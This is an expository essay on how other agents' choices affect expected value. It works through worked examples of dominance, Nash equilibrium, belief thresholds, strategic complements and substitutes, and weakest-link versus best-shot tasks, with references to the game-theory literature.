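# How Other Agents' Choices Change the Expected Value of an Action

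## Expected value when the result depends on other people

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If a crop earns a farmer 100 in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, and the farmer gives a wet year a probability of 0.7, planting has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Decision theory, which studies the choices of a single agent, bases its standard advice on this average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives that advice as a slogan, which is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

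People are often unsure what other people will do. A shopkeeper who is thinking of opening on Sundays would like to know whether the shop across the road will open too. Game theory studies choices like this, where each agent's result depends on what all of them do. The shopkeeper can still calculate an expected value, but the probabilities are hard to estimate because the other owner may also be trying to predict what she will do.

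### Crusoe and the trader

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave an early statement of the difference in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that launched game theory. They compared Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with a participant in an exchange economy. Crusoe has certain goods and certain wants, and he alone controls the variables that determine his satisfaction. His problem may be laborious, but it is an ordinary maximisation problem. Bad weather does not change this, because weather follows fixed statistical laws, so Crusoe can give each kind of season a probability and maximise his expected satisfaction.

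A trader's result depends on what other people offer and accept. She controls only some of the variables that determine the quantity she is trying to maximise, and the people who control the rest are trying to maximise quantities of their own. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has what von Neumann and Morgenstern call "dead" data, whereas the trader has to deal with data such as prices, which result from other people's decisions. Her expectations about those decisions guide her own, and the decisions in turn reflect what others expect of her. Adding a second person to the island would change the kind of problem Crusoe faces, while adding more goods would only lengthen his calculation.

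A trader may be in the same position as Crusoe if the market is so large that no single participant can move the price. Each participant then faces fixed conditions and can maximise alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped that large numbers would simplify the problem in this way, but they did not accept this as an established result, partly because many small participants can form a few large coalitions.

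### Acts, payoffs and beliefs

A choice against nature can be set out in a table. Steele (2014), in *Choice Models*, uses the example of Mary, who is buying health insurance. The rows are her possible acts, which are the insurance packages she could buy. The columns are possible states of the world, such as Mary having only minor ailments over the next ten years or having something worse. Each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state. Mary assigns a probability to each state and a number to each outcome, then calculates the expected value of each act.

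Such a table becomes a game when its columns stand for another agent's choices. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) defines a game in strategic form as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number, the player's payoff, to every combination of everyone's actions. The players choose simultaneously, which mainly means that no player knows any other player's action when choosing her own (Osborne, *Nash Equilibrium*, 2004).

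The payoffs must be numbers that can be meaningfully averaged, so a ranking is not enough. Steele shows how to get such numbers using the example of a traveller who prefers Rome to Barcelona and Barcelona to Paris. Rome gets a utility of 1 and Paris gets 0. Barcelona's utility is the chance of Rome in a lottery between Rome and Paris that the traveller finds exactly as good as Barcelona. If that chance is 0.8, Barcelona has a utility of 0.8. Each scale applies to only one person, so Ana's 5 cannot be compared with Ben's 5, and standard game theory never needs such a comparison.

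With the payoffs in place, the expected value of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Here *s* is a combination of choices by the other agents, *u(a, s)* is the agent's payoff when she does *a* and they do *s*, and *p(s)* is the probability she assigns to *s*. The sum Σ is over every such combination. The probabilities *p* together make up the agent's belief. Her uncertainty about which *s* will occur is strategic uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the weather or the payoffs themselves.

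### Ana and Ben's project

Ana and Ben share a project. If it succeeds, each gains 10 units of utility, whoever did the work. Each decides whether to work or idle without knowing the other's choice. Working lowers the worker's utility by 3 units, and a worker's attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the other's attempt. In version A, one success is enough, as when two people search for the same lost document. In version B, both attempts must succeed, as when each writes half of a program that will not run without the other half.

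In version A, if Ana works and Ben idles, she gets 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3. If both work, the project fails only when both attempts fail, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so it succeeds with probability 0.84 and Ana gets 0.84 × 10 − 3 = 5.4. If she idles while Ben works, she gets 0.6 × 10 = 6. If both idle, she gets 0.

In version B, Ana cannot succeed alone, so if she works while Ben idles, she gets −3. If both work, both attempts succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and her expected value is 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. If she idles, the project cannot succeed, and she gets 0 whatever Ben does.

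| Ana's act | Version A, Ben idles | Version A, Ben works | Version B, Ben idles | Version B, Ben works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 | 5.4 | −3 | 0.6 |
| Idle | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Ben's table is the same with the names exchanged.

The table shows only the uncertainty about Ben's choice. The payoffs already average over the luck of each attempt. For example, 5.4 is an average over the ways in which two attempts can turn out. In a 1982 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kadane and Larkey made the general point that in a game the players meet only once, a player can average out everything she is unsure of except her opponent's behaviour.

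Suppose Ana believes that Ben will work with probability *p* = 1/2. In version A, working has an expected value of ½ × 3 + ½ × 5.4 = 4.2, and idling has ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3, so she should work. In version B, working has an expected value of ½ × (−3) + ½ × 0.6 = −1.2, and idling has 0, so she should idle. The versions differ only in how the two attempts combine, since her belief about Ben, the cost of working and the value of the project are the same in both.

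Both rows of that calculation used the same probability, 1/2, because Ana assumed that her probability that Ben works does not vary with what she does. This assumption is called act independence, and decision theorists often build a version of it into the description of a problem. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* counts a decision problem as well-formed only if the agent does not believe she can causally influence which state obtains. The assumption can fail if, for instance, Ben will see Ana's choice before he makes his own, or the two think so much alike that her choice is evidence about his. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which Titelbaum's chapter *Decision Theory* presents as an improvement on Leonard Savage's older theory, applies to cases where states depend probabilistically on acts.

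### Dominance, best response and equilibrium

Sometimes an agent can choose well without any belief about what the others will do. Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines one act as dominating another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. In an example from Osborne, similar to Ana and Ben's, two friends on a joint project can each work hard or goof off. If the other works hard, working hard brings 2 and goofing off brings 3. If the other goofs off, working hard brings 0 and goofing off brings 1. Goofing off dominates, although both friends would rather both work hard (2 each) than both goof off (1 each). Games with this pattern of preferences are called Prisoner's Dilemmas, after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to inform on the other.

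Neither version of Ana's problem contains a dominated act. In version A working is better only if Ben idles, and in version B only if he works. But if working in version A subtracted 7 from each worker's payoff instead of 3, it would bring Ana −1 if Ben idled and 1.4 if he worked, while idling would still bring her 0 and 6. Idling would then dominate, and since both would get 1.4 if both worked and 0 if both idled, the project would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same is true for any deduction between 6 and 8.4.

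Dominance also helps in interpreting experiments. Osborne reports one in which subjects played a Prisoner's Dilemma 20 times against different opponents, and 78% of them chose the dominant act in the last ten rounds. The dominant act is best under every belief about the opponent, so misjudging opponents cannot explain why the rest chose differently. Either those subjects did not choose rationally or they cared about something besides the payoffs in the table, such as the other person's earnings. Osborne thinks the existing experiments are not enough to tell which.

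When no act dominates, the agent needs a belief about what others will do. A best response is an act with the highest expected value given that belief. At *p* = 1/2, Ana's best response is to work in version A and to idle in version B. If she were certain that Ben would work, her best response would be to idle in version A (6 versus 5.4) and to work in version B (0.6 versus 0).

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. Version A has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where Ana works and Ben idles and one where Ben works and Ana idles. Version B also has two, one where both work and one where both idle. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to their actions. Matching Pennies has no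 equilibrium without mixed strategies. In this game, two people each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side.

Osborne separates equilibrium into two components: each player chooses rationally given her belief, and each player's belief is correct. The first can hold without the second. Suppose that in version A both Ana and Ben give the other a probability of 1/2 of working. Each then works, which is the best response to that belief, and gets 5.4, although idling would have brought 6. Both calculated expected value correctly, but from incorrect beliefs. Osborne justifies the assumption of correct beliefs by players' long experience of the game against a changing set of opponents, which Ana and Ben lack because they meet over a single project.

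### Are other people just another part of the world?

So far Ana has treated Ben much as Crusoe treats the weather. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, this is correct. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), he wrote that there is "no special concept of rationality" for situations where several agents' actions determine the outcome. On his view, an agent has degrees of belief about what other agents will do, just as she does about chance events and natural disasters. Ben's payoffs matter to Ana only as evidence, which she combines with her opinion of how rational he is to help her predict what he will do.

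Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, defends a view taken largely from Stalnaker and illustrates it with a choice between two acts. The safe act pays 1 for certain, and the risky act pays 4 in one state of the world and 0 in the other. The risky act is better if the probability of the good state exceeds 1/4, but the problem doesn't give that probability, so we can't say what the agent should do. In a second version, the two states are the choices of a second player, who gets 0 from the choice that helps the first player and 1 from the other, whatever the first player does. If the first player knows this and knows that the second is rational, she can be sure that the second won't make the helpful choice, so she takes the safe 1. Her payoffs and decision rule are the same as before, but she can now work out the probability that was missing from the first version. Weatherson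 holds that game theory is distinctive because its probabilities are something to solve for.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the opposite view, that a participant cannot describe the variables other people control by statistical assumptions. They reasoned that the others follow rational principles just as the participant does, and that no procedure that ignores those principles can be correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* similarly argues that a rational agent among others should ask how to respond to people who have beliefs about what she will do, rather than what to do given what is likely to happen.

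Matching Pennies shows why this might matter. Suppose Ana wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and she gives Ben a probability of 0.7 of showing heads. Heads then has an expected value of 0.4 for her and tails −0.4, so she shows heads. But if Ben can reconstruct her reasoning, he will show tails, and her estimate of 0.7 was bad because she acted on it. A rain forecast, by contrast, does not become wrong because someone acts on it by packing an umbrella. Sugden (1991) raised the general worry in *Rational Choice*. In game theory, a player is supposed to treat her opponent's acts as states of nature and also recognise that the opponent is rational in the same sense as she is, and it is not obvious that anyone can coherently do both.

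Stalnaker can accept much of this. In the same paper, he grants that reasoning becomes complicated once agents must take account of each other's deliberation, since each has to consider what the others believe about the effects of her possible choices. But he thinks the complications arise in forming the belief, and that once Ana has her probabilities she maximises expected value like anyone else. His opponents doubt that the two stages can be separated so cleanly. Part of the dispute is over whether rationality itself determines what a player should expect of other rational players. Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, held that it does. *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) summarises the opposing view of Kadane and Larkey, who treat another player's rationality as an empirical question like any other.

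## When others' acts change the best choice and when they change only the payoff

To choose between working and idling, Ana needs only the difference between their expected values. For a given choice by Ben, her gain from working is her payoff from working minus her payoff from idling. In version A of the project, where one success is enough, her gain is 3 − 0 = 3 if Ben idles and 5.4 − 6 = −0.6 if he works. If the probability *p* that Ben will work is 1/2, her expected gain is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−0.6) = 1.2, which equals the expected value of working (4.2) minus that of idling (3). She should work if her expected gain is positive and idle if it is negative.

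### Payoffs that drop out

Suppose Ben brings lunch whenever he works. Ana values the lunch at 4 and gets it whether or not she works. Her payoffs when Ben works rise from 5.4 and 6 to 9.4 and 10. At *p* = 1/2, the lunch adds 2 to the expected value of each act, so her expected gain from working is still 1.2. Ana has more reason to hope that Ben works, but the lunch doesn't affect whether she should work or idle.

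*Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) gives the general rule that a player prefers one act to another if the payoff differences between them, weighted by her belief about what the others will do, add up to more than zero. Adding an amount that depends only on what the others do does not change her choice, because it changes both payoffs equally and cancels out of the difference. Multiplying all her payoffs by the same positive number does not change her choice either, because the sum of the differences keeps its sign. In an example from *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021), multiplying player 1's dollar payoffs by 5, or adding 10 dollars to her payoff in each outcome where player 2 plays his third strategy, does not change her best responses.

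Tewolde also proved a converse: among changes that adjust each payoff separately, only these preserve best responses in every game. Other changes can preserve them in a particular game, as in an example from Morris and Ui where both players have three acts. A player's first act pays 1, −1 or −2, depending on the opponent's choice, her second always pays 0, and her third pays −2, −1 or 1. Doubling every payoff of the first act never changes which act is best. Under any belief, at most one of the two risky acts has a positive expected value, so comparing each one's expected value with 0 is enough to find the best act, and doubling an expected value does not change its sign.

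The cancellation relies on act independence. If Ben were watching Ana, he might work with probability 0.75 when she worked and 0.5 when she idled. The lunch would then add 3 to the expected value of her working but only 2 to that of her idling, so it would give her a reason to work.

A payoff that doesn't affect anyone's choice can still determine how good the result is. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) divides any game into three components. One of them, the "nonstrategic" component, doesn't affect the equilibria but has a large effect on their efficiency. In Osborne's example of two friends, each friend's hard work raises the other's payoff by 2, whether the other works hard or goofs off. Without that benefit, goofing off would always give a payoff of 1 and working hard a payoff of 0, so both friends would goof off, and they could do no better. With the benefit, they still both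 goof off, but both would prefer that they both worked hard.

### The belief threshold

The same subtraction gives a general rule for two agents who each either act or do not act. Let *g₀* be an agent's gain from acting if the other does not act, *g₁* her gain if the other does, and *p* her probability that the other acts. Her expected gain is

G(p) = (1 − p) g₀ + p g₁ = g₀ + p (g₁ − g₀)

As *p* rises from 0 to 1, this moves in a straight line from *g₀* to *g₁*. If both gains are positive, acting dominates, and if both are negative, not acting dominates. The agent's belief then makes no difference. If one gain is positive and the other negative, the line crosses zero at

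p* = g₀ / (g₀ − g₁)

This is the belief threshold, the probability at which she is indifferent. She should act when *p* is below the threshold if *g₀* is the positive one, and when *p* is above it if *g₁* is.

In version A, *g₀* = 3 and *g₁* = −0.6, so the threshold is 3/3.6 = 5/6. Ana works only if she thinks Ben is less than 5/6 likely to work. In version B, where both attempts must succeed, *g₀* = −3 and *g₁* = 0.6. The threshold is again 5/6, but Ana works only if she thinks Ben is more than 5/6 likely to work.

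Ana therefore doesn't need an exact probability. In version A she should work whether *p* is 0.2 or 0.8, and she needs to think harder about Ben only if she can't tell whether *p* is above or below 5/6. A mistake when *p* is close to 5/6 also reduces her expected payoff only slightly. At *p* = 0.8, her expected gain from working is 3 − 3.6 × 0.8 = 0.12, so idling would lose her only 0.12 on average.

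### Spillovers and strategic complements

Ben's working can change Ana's payoff, and it can also change her gain from working. A spillover is the effect of one agent's act on another's payoff, positive if it raises the payoff and negative if it lowers it. Two agents' acts are strategic complements if one agent's acting raises the other's gain from acting, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. Heifetz (2012), in *Cooperation and conflict, strategic complements and substitutes*, distinguishes between a player wanting others to intensify their actions and wanting to intensify her own when they do. In version A, Ana wants Ben to work, but she would rather idle if he does.

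The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" come from work on competition between firms. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (discussion paper 1983, journal version 1985), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer studied firms that meet in more than one market. A firm's actions in one market can change its marginal costs in another, and its competitors may then change their strategies there. Whether this helps the firm depends partly on how aggressive play, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity, affects the extra profit competitors would make by being slightly more aggressive themselves. If aggressive play raises that extra profit, the products are strategic complements, and if it lowers it, they are strategic substitutes. The distinction also helps to show when a firm benefits from a move that influences its rivals' later choices.

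Two products can be substitutes for shoppers even when their prices are strategic complements for the sellers. If one brand of coffee becomes more expensive, the seller of a competing brand will typically want to raise its price too. *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (Potters and Suetens, 2009) describes price competition between substitute goods as a typical case of strategic complements.

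Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, gave the two ideas separate mathematical definitions. They wanted a common framework for several models in which an economy stays at a low level of activity because people fail to coordinate. In their game each agent chooses a level of some activity, such as effort, and *V(eᵢ, e)* is the payoff to agent *i* from choosing *eᵢ* when all the others choose *e*. A subscript 1 means the rate of change as the agent's own level rises, and a subscript 2 means the rate of change as the others' level rises. Spillovers are positive if *V₂* > 0 and negative if *V₂* < 0. The game has strategic complementarity if *V₁₂* > 0, which means that higher effort by the others increases the agent's return on a little more effort, and strategic substitutability if *V₁₂* < 0.

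The project fits these definitions if Ana and Ben can choose how hard to try. Let *x* be the probability that Ana's attempt succeeds, *y* the probability that Ben's does, and *k(x)* the cost to Ana of reaching *x*.

- In version A, V = 10(x + y − xy) − k(x), so V₂ = 10(1 − x) and V₁₂ = −10.
- In version B, V = 10xy − k(x), so V₂ = 10x and V₁₂ = 10.

Ben's effort doesn't hurt Ana in either version. In version A, her success matters only if Ben fails, so the return on her effort falls as he tries harder. The return rises in version B, where her success matters only if he also succeeds.

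*V₁₂* determines how one agent's best choice responds to the others' choices, and Cooper and John showed that complementarity makes a shock to one agent multiply through the group. Whether everyone could do better by changing their efforts together depends on *V₂*. At an equilibrium inside the range of possible efforts, *V₁* is zero, so an agent loses almost nothing by raising her own effort slightly. If everyone does so and *V₂* is positive, each gains from the others' extra effort. Cooper and John concluded that a symmetric equilibrium with spillovers is inefficient, whether the efforts are complements or substitutes.

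When agents choose between separate acts there are no derivatives, and a comparison of differences replaces *V₁₂*. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, a survey of the theory, call the condition for complementarity "increasing differences". With two acts each, it means that *g₁* is at least as large as *g₀*. Written out in payoffs, with the agent's own act first, the difference between the two gains is

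g₁ − g₀ = [u(act, act) − u(act, not)] − [u(not, act) − u(not, not)]

The first bracket is the spillover the agent receives if she acts, and the second is the spillover if she doesn't. The acts are complements if the other agent's act is better for her, or less bad, when she acts than when she doesn't. Complements and substitutes always involve spillovers, as Potters and Suetens note, because the brackets can differ only if at least one of them is not zero. Spillovers can also exist without either relation. Ben's lunch adds 4 to both brackets, and the 4s cancel when one bracket is subtracted from the other.

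### Four cases with the same threshold

Positive and negative spillovers can each occur with either complements or substitutes. Versions A and B of the project both have positive spillovers, so covering negative spillovers requires two more cases.

Suppose Ana and Ben live beside a small pond. Going out to fish costs 1. One person fishing alone catches fish worth 6, but two people disturb the water so much that neither catches anything. If Ana fishes, she gains 5 if Ben stays away and loses 1 if he fishes too. If she stays away, she gains nothing. Her expected gain from fishing is 5 − 6*p*, where *p* is the probability that Ben fishes, so she fishes only if *p* is below 5/6.

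Now suppose a government must decide whether to arm without knowing whether a rival state will. If the government arms, its payoff is −5 if the rival is unarmed and −6 if the rival is armed. If it stays unarmed, its payoff is 0 if the rival is unarmed and −7 if the rival is armed. The gain from arming is therefore −5 in the first case and −6 − (−7) = 1 in the second. If *p* is the probability that the rival arms, the expected gain is −5 + 6*p*, so the government arms only if *p* is above 5/6.

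| Case | Gain if the other does not act | Gain if the other acts | Spillover on an agent who acts | Spillover on an agent who does not | Relation | Act if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project, version A | 3 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 6 | Substitutes | p < 5/6 |
| Project, version B | −3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0 | Complements | p > 5/6 |
| Fishing pond | 5 | −1 | −6 | 0 | Substitutes | p < 5/6 |
| Arms race | −5 | 1 | −1 | −7 | Complements | p > 5/6 |

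Help from another agent can weaken the reason to act. In version A, Ben's work is worth 6 to Ana if she idles but only 2.4 if she works, because sometimes both attempts succeed and one was unnecessary. Harm can have the opposite effect, as it does when the rival's weapons reduce the government's payoff by 7 if it is unarmed but by only 1 if it is armed. The more likely the rival is to arm, the stronger the government's reason to arm, even though its best outcome is that neither side does.

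In everyday speech, Ben's fishing at the pond and the rival's weapons are both interference, and both lower another agent's payoff. But Ben's fishing also lowers Ana's gain from fishing, while the rival's weapons raise the government's gain from arming. An agent who knows only that another agent's act is harmful therefore can't tell whether to do more or less in response.

Two of the spillovers in the table are zero. In version B, the project can't succeed if Ana idles, so she wants Ben to work when she works and is indifferent when she idles. At the pond, Ben's fishing makes no difference to her if she stays home. In both cases, the whole interaction comes from Ben's effect on her payoff when she acts.

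The pond and the arms race are versions of one model by Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. Two leaders each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. The hawkish action costs *c*, and it brings a benefit *μ* if the opponent is dovish. A dovish leader who faces a hawk loses *d*, and two doves get 0. If the opponent is hawkish with probability *p*, the expected gain from being hawkish is

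μ − c + (d − μ) p

The actions are complements if *d* is larger than *μ*, that is, if being caught defenceless matters more than gaining an advantage over a dove. They are substitutes if *μ* is larger. The arms race has *c* = 6, *μ* = 1 and *d* = 7. The pond has *c* = 1, *μ* = 6 and *d* = 0, which is just outside the model because Baliga and Sjöström assume *d* is positive.

In their model, leaders differ in *c*, the cost of being hawkish, and this cost determines whether a leader's belief about his opponent affects his choice. With *μ* = 1 and *d* = 7, a leader whose cost is below 1 is always hawkish, and one whose cost is above 7 is always dovish. Between those values he wants to match his opponent, and Baliga and Sjöström call him a coordination type. He is hawkish if he thinks the probability that his opponent will be hawkish is above (*c* − 1)/6, so reducing his cost from 6 to 4 lowers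 this threshold from 5/6 to 1/2. If *μ* is larger than *d*, leaders with intermediate costs are opportunistic types, who are hawkish only if they think the opponent is likely enough to be dovish. Ana at the pond chooses the same way.

Potters and Suetens tested whether the distinction affects how people behave. Each pair of subjects played one of four versions of a game for a fixed number of rounds, choosing numbers with no mention of prices or quantities. The versions combined either positive or negative spillovers with either complements or substitutes. The payoffs from equilibrium play, full cooperation and the best defection against a cooperator were the same in all four. Subjects cooperated significantly more with complements. Potters and Suetens had expected this, because a player who best responds to a partner's cooperative move also cooperates more under complements, though by less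 than the partner did, and cooperates less under substitutes.

The result may not extend to games without a fixed end. In *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021) found that first-round choices in such games were significantly more cooperative under substitutes than under complements. Complementarity therefore affects how people play, but it does not by itself favour cooperation.

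### How the description of the acts affects the sign

Whether acts count as complements or substitutes depends on which option is described as the act. At the pond, Ana's fishing and Ben's fishing are substitutes. If an analyst instead describes Ana's choice as whether to stay away, her gain from staying away is −5 if Ben does not fish and 1 if he does, so her staying away and his fishing are complements. The payoffs are the same under both descriptions, so Ana still fishes only if Ben's probability of fishing is below 5/6.

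Vives and Vravosinos describe the same device for two firms that choose how much to produce. The quantities are typically strategic substitutes, but counting one firm's quantity in reverse turns the game into one of complements, so all the theorems about complements apply. The device is for two-player games, because if three players' acts are all substitutes for one another, reversing one player's acts still leaves the other two players' acts as substitutes.

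Reversing both players' acts, so that "acting" at the pond means staying away for both Ana and Ben, changes the sign of the spillover but leaves the acts substitutes. Ben's acting now raises Ana's payoff by 6 when she fishes, instead of lowering it by 6. Her gain from staying away is 1 if Ben fishes and −5 if he stays away too, so she still gains less from acting when he acts. Potters and Suetens used this kind of reversal to turn games with positive spillovers into games with negative ones without changing anyone's incentives.

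Actions often have a natural order, such as from less effort to more or from unarmed to armed, which makes the labels informative. Vives and Vravosinos point out that a researcher who could choose the order after seeing a game's equilibria could present most games as games of complements, but they add that this has little practical use. The labels for version B and the arms race are informative only because working and arming are the obvious choices for what counts as acting.

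Whether firms' choices are strategic complements or substitutes can also depend on whether they set prices or quantities. But according to Bulow and colleagues, demand matters as well, so prices are not always complements or quantities always substitutes. Prices are strategic complements when demand is linear, and quantities are too when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% change in price always changes sales by the same percentage.

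The units of the payoff can also determine whether people's acts are complementary or substitutive. Suppose Ana and Ben run a small business that leaves Ana with 10 dollars a day if neither works, 20 if one works and 35 if both do. Measured in dollars, her gain from working is 10 without Ben and 15 with him, so their work is complementary. But if her utility is the natural logarithm of her income, the gain is about 0.69 without Ben and 0.56 with him, so their work is substitutive. Expected value calculations use utilities, so Ana's choice depends on the second comparison. If the effort of working lowers her utility by 0.6, she should work only if Ben's probability of working is below about 0.7. Cooper and John's analysis of a shared production process contains the same effect. Other people's effort may make mine more productive, but it also gives me more to consume, which makes any further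 consumption worth less to me.

### Interactions that change sign

Two agents can respond differently to each other's choices. Baliga and Sjöström cite research by Jaeger and Paserman on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. If that is right, violence was a complement for Israel and perhaps a substitute for the Palestinians. Vives and Vravosinos cite a 2019 study of Belgian manufacturers by Amiti and colleagues, which found strong complementarities in pricing among large firms and none among small ones.

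The sign can also change for a single agent as more of the others act. Vives and Vravosinos note that many games have best responses that rise in one range and fall in another. Cooper and John allow for spillovers that are positive in some ranges and negative in others.

The shopkeeper who was thinking of opening on Sundays may be in this position if her street has many shops. Suppose she loses 1 by opening alone, because nobody comes. If a few others open, the street attracts shoppers and she gains 3. If all of them open, they divide the shoppers and she gains only 1. As more shops open, her gain from opening rises and then falls.

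If she gives a probability of 0.6 to no other shop opening and 0.4 to a few opening, her expected gain from opening is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, so she should open. If she gives 0.6 to none and 0.4 to all, her expected gain is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, so she should stay closed. This is true even though she expects more shops to open than in the first case, and would open herself if she were certain that they all would. The probability that at least one other shop opens is 0.4 in both cases, so she can't decide by checking whether it passes some threshold. She needs a probability for each number of shops that might open.

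## Tasks where one success is enough and tasks where everyone must succeed

In a joint project, how a worker's gain changes with the number of other workers depends on how the attempts combine into a result. Suppose more people join Ana and Ben's project, and each worker's attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*.

If one success is enough, as in version A, another worker makes a difference only if her own attempt succeeds and everyone else's fails. With *m* others already working, she raises the project's chance of success by

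q (1 − q)^m

At *q* = 0.6, the first worker adds 0.6 to the probability of success, the second 0.24 and the third 0.096. With the same benefit of 10 and cost of 3 as before, a worker's own gain is −0.6 when one other person works and −2.04 when two do. Each additional worker multiplies the next one's contribution by 1 − *q*, so the acts are strategic substitutes for any *q* between 0 and 1.

A second worker can still be good for the group, even though that worker personally gains only 2.4 and gives up 3 by working. If only Ana and Ben benefit, the extra 0.24 chance of success is worth 4.8 to the two of them together, which is more than 3. With three beneficiaries, a second worker adds 7.2 in total and a third adds 2.88, so the group does best with two workers.

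If all *N* people must succeed, the project's chance of success is the product of their individual chances, *q₁q₂…q_N*. Raising Ana's chance by 0.1 raises this product by 0.1 times the product of the others' chances. With two colleagues, that is 0.081 if each succeeds with probability 0.9, but only 0.025 if each succeeds with probability 0.5. The acts are strategic complements because Ana's effort adds more when her colleagues are more likely to succeed. When three people must each succeed with *q* = 0.6, the first two workers add nothing and the third adds 0.216. That is worth 2.16 to Ana, less than her cost of 3, so she should idle even if she is certain that both others will work.

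The economist Michael Kremer used this multiplication in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his production function, a firm's output is proportional to its workers' *q*s multiplied together, where *q* is the average share of the product's value that survives a worker's task. Small differences in skill therefore have large effects. With ten tasks, workers with *q* = 0.99 preserve about 90% of the value, while workers with *q* = 0.95 preserve only about 60%.

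Kremer also showed that firms with this technology will group workers of similar skill. Suppose two workers with *q* = 0.9 and two with *q* = 0.5 form two pairs. Pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 expected successful pairs, and mixing them gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. If each pair needed only one success, mixing would be better, with 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 against 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74.

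### Not knowing who will work

Ana usually has to decide without knowing how many others will work. Suppose each of *n* others works with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Each of them then contributes a success with probability *pq*. If one success is enough, Ana's work matters only when none of them contributes one, so her expected addition is

q (1 − pq)^n

If everyone must succeed, it matters only when all of them do, and her expected addition is

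q (pq)^n

With *n* = 1 and *q* = 0.6, both formulas again give the belief threshold of 5/6. Larger groups move the two thresholds in opposite directions. The table shows both thresholds for *q* = 0.9, with the same benefit of 10 and cost of 3.

| Number of others | One success enough: work if *p* is below | All must succeed: work if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
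| 4 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

When everyone must succeed and there are 11 or more others, Ana should idle regardless of whether she believes the others will work. Even if they all work, the chance that they all succeed is too small to make working worthwhile for her.

Replacing the uncertain number of workers with its average gives the wrong value. If four others each work with probability 1/2, Ana's expected addition in version A at *q* = 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.144. That is 50% more than the 0.096 she would add if exactly two others, the average number, were certain to work. The difference arises because her attempt is worth much more when few others work.

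### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The formulas also assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently. Let *r* be the probability that both attempts succeed when Ana and Ben both work. The second worker adds *q* − *r* to the probability of success if one success is enough, and *r* if both are needed. If the attempts are independent, *r* is *q*², or 0.36 at *q* = 0.6.

Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that someone has shredded the document Ana and Ben are looking for, and that each of them finds it with probability 0.8 if it still exists. Each attempt still succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, but *r* rises to 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.48. The second searcher adds only 0.12, half of what she would add if the attempts were independent. In version B, a shared risk of the same size, such as a server failure that would ruin both halves of the program, raises the second worker's contribution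 from 0.36 to 0.48. The belief threshold falls from 5/6 to 5/8 in both versions. If Ana's probability that Ben will work is between 5/8 and 5/6, she should now idle in version A and work in version B, the reverse of what she should have done before.

Ana and Ben could also search different parts of the building so that their successes overlap as little as possible. With *q* = 0.6 each, the smallest possible *r* is 0.2, so the second searcher adds 0.4 to the chance of success. Each gains 4 − 3 = 1 by searching even if the other is certain to search, so searching dominates. Their efforts are still substitutes, but too weakly to affect either person's choice.

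### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

Economists apply the same distinction to public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Economists usually assume that contributions add up, but Jack Hirshleifer described two other cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In one, the residents of a low-lying island each build the stretch of sea wall along their own land, and the water comes in at the lowest point. Everyone's protection depends on the smallest contribution, so the wall is a weakest-link good. In the other, several missile batteries around a city fire at an incoming warhead, and one hit is enough. The largest contribution determines the result, which makes the defence a best-shot good.

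If two neighbours' walls are 3 and 5 metres high, only raising the 3-metre wall gives them both more protection. A higher wall next door can therefore give a resident a reason to build higher, so the contributions are complements. With a best-shot good, a contribution matters only if it exceeds all the others, so a large contribution by one person removes the others' reason to make one. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less severely than goods whose contributions add up, and best-shot goods more severely. Weakest-link groups can still end up with low walls if each member expects the others to build low. In experiments where the lowest effort determines everyone's payoff, groups often end up with low effort.

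Kremer's product differs from a pure weakest link because it rises when any worker improves, even the best one in the firm. Many tasks fall between needing one success and needing everyone to succeed, such as a petition that needs a certain number of signatures.

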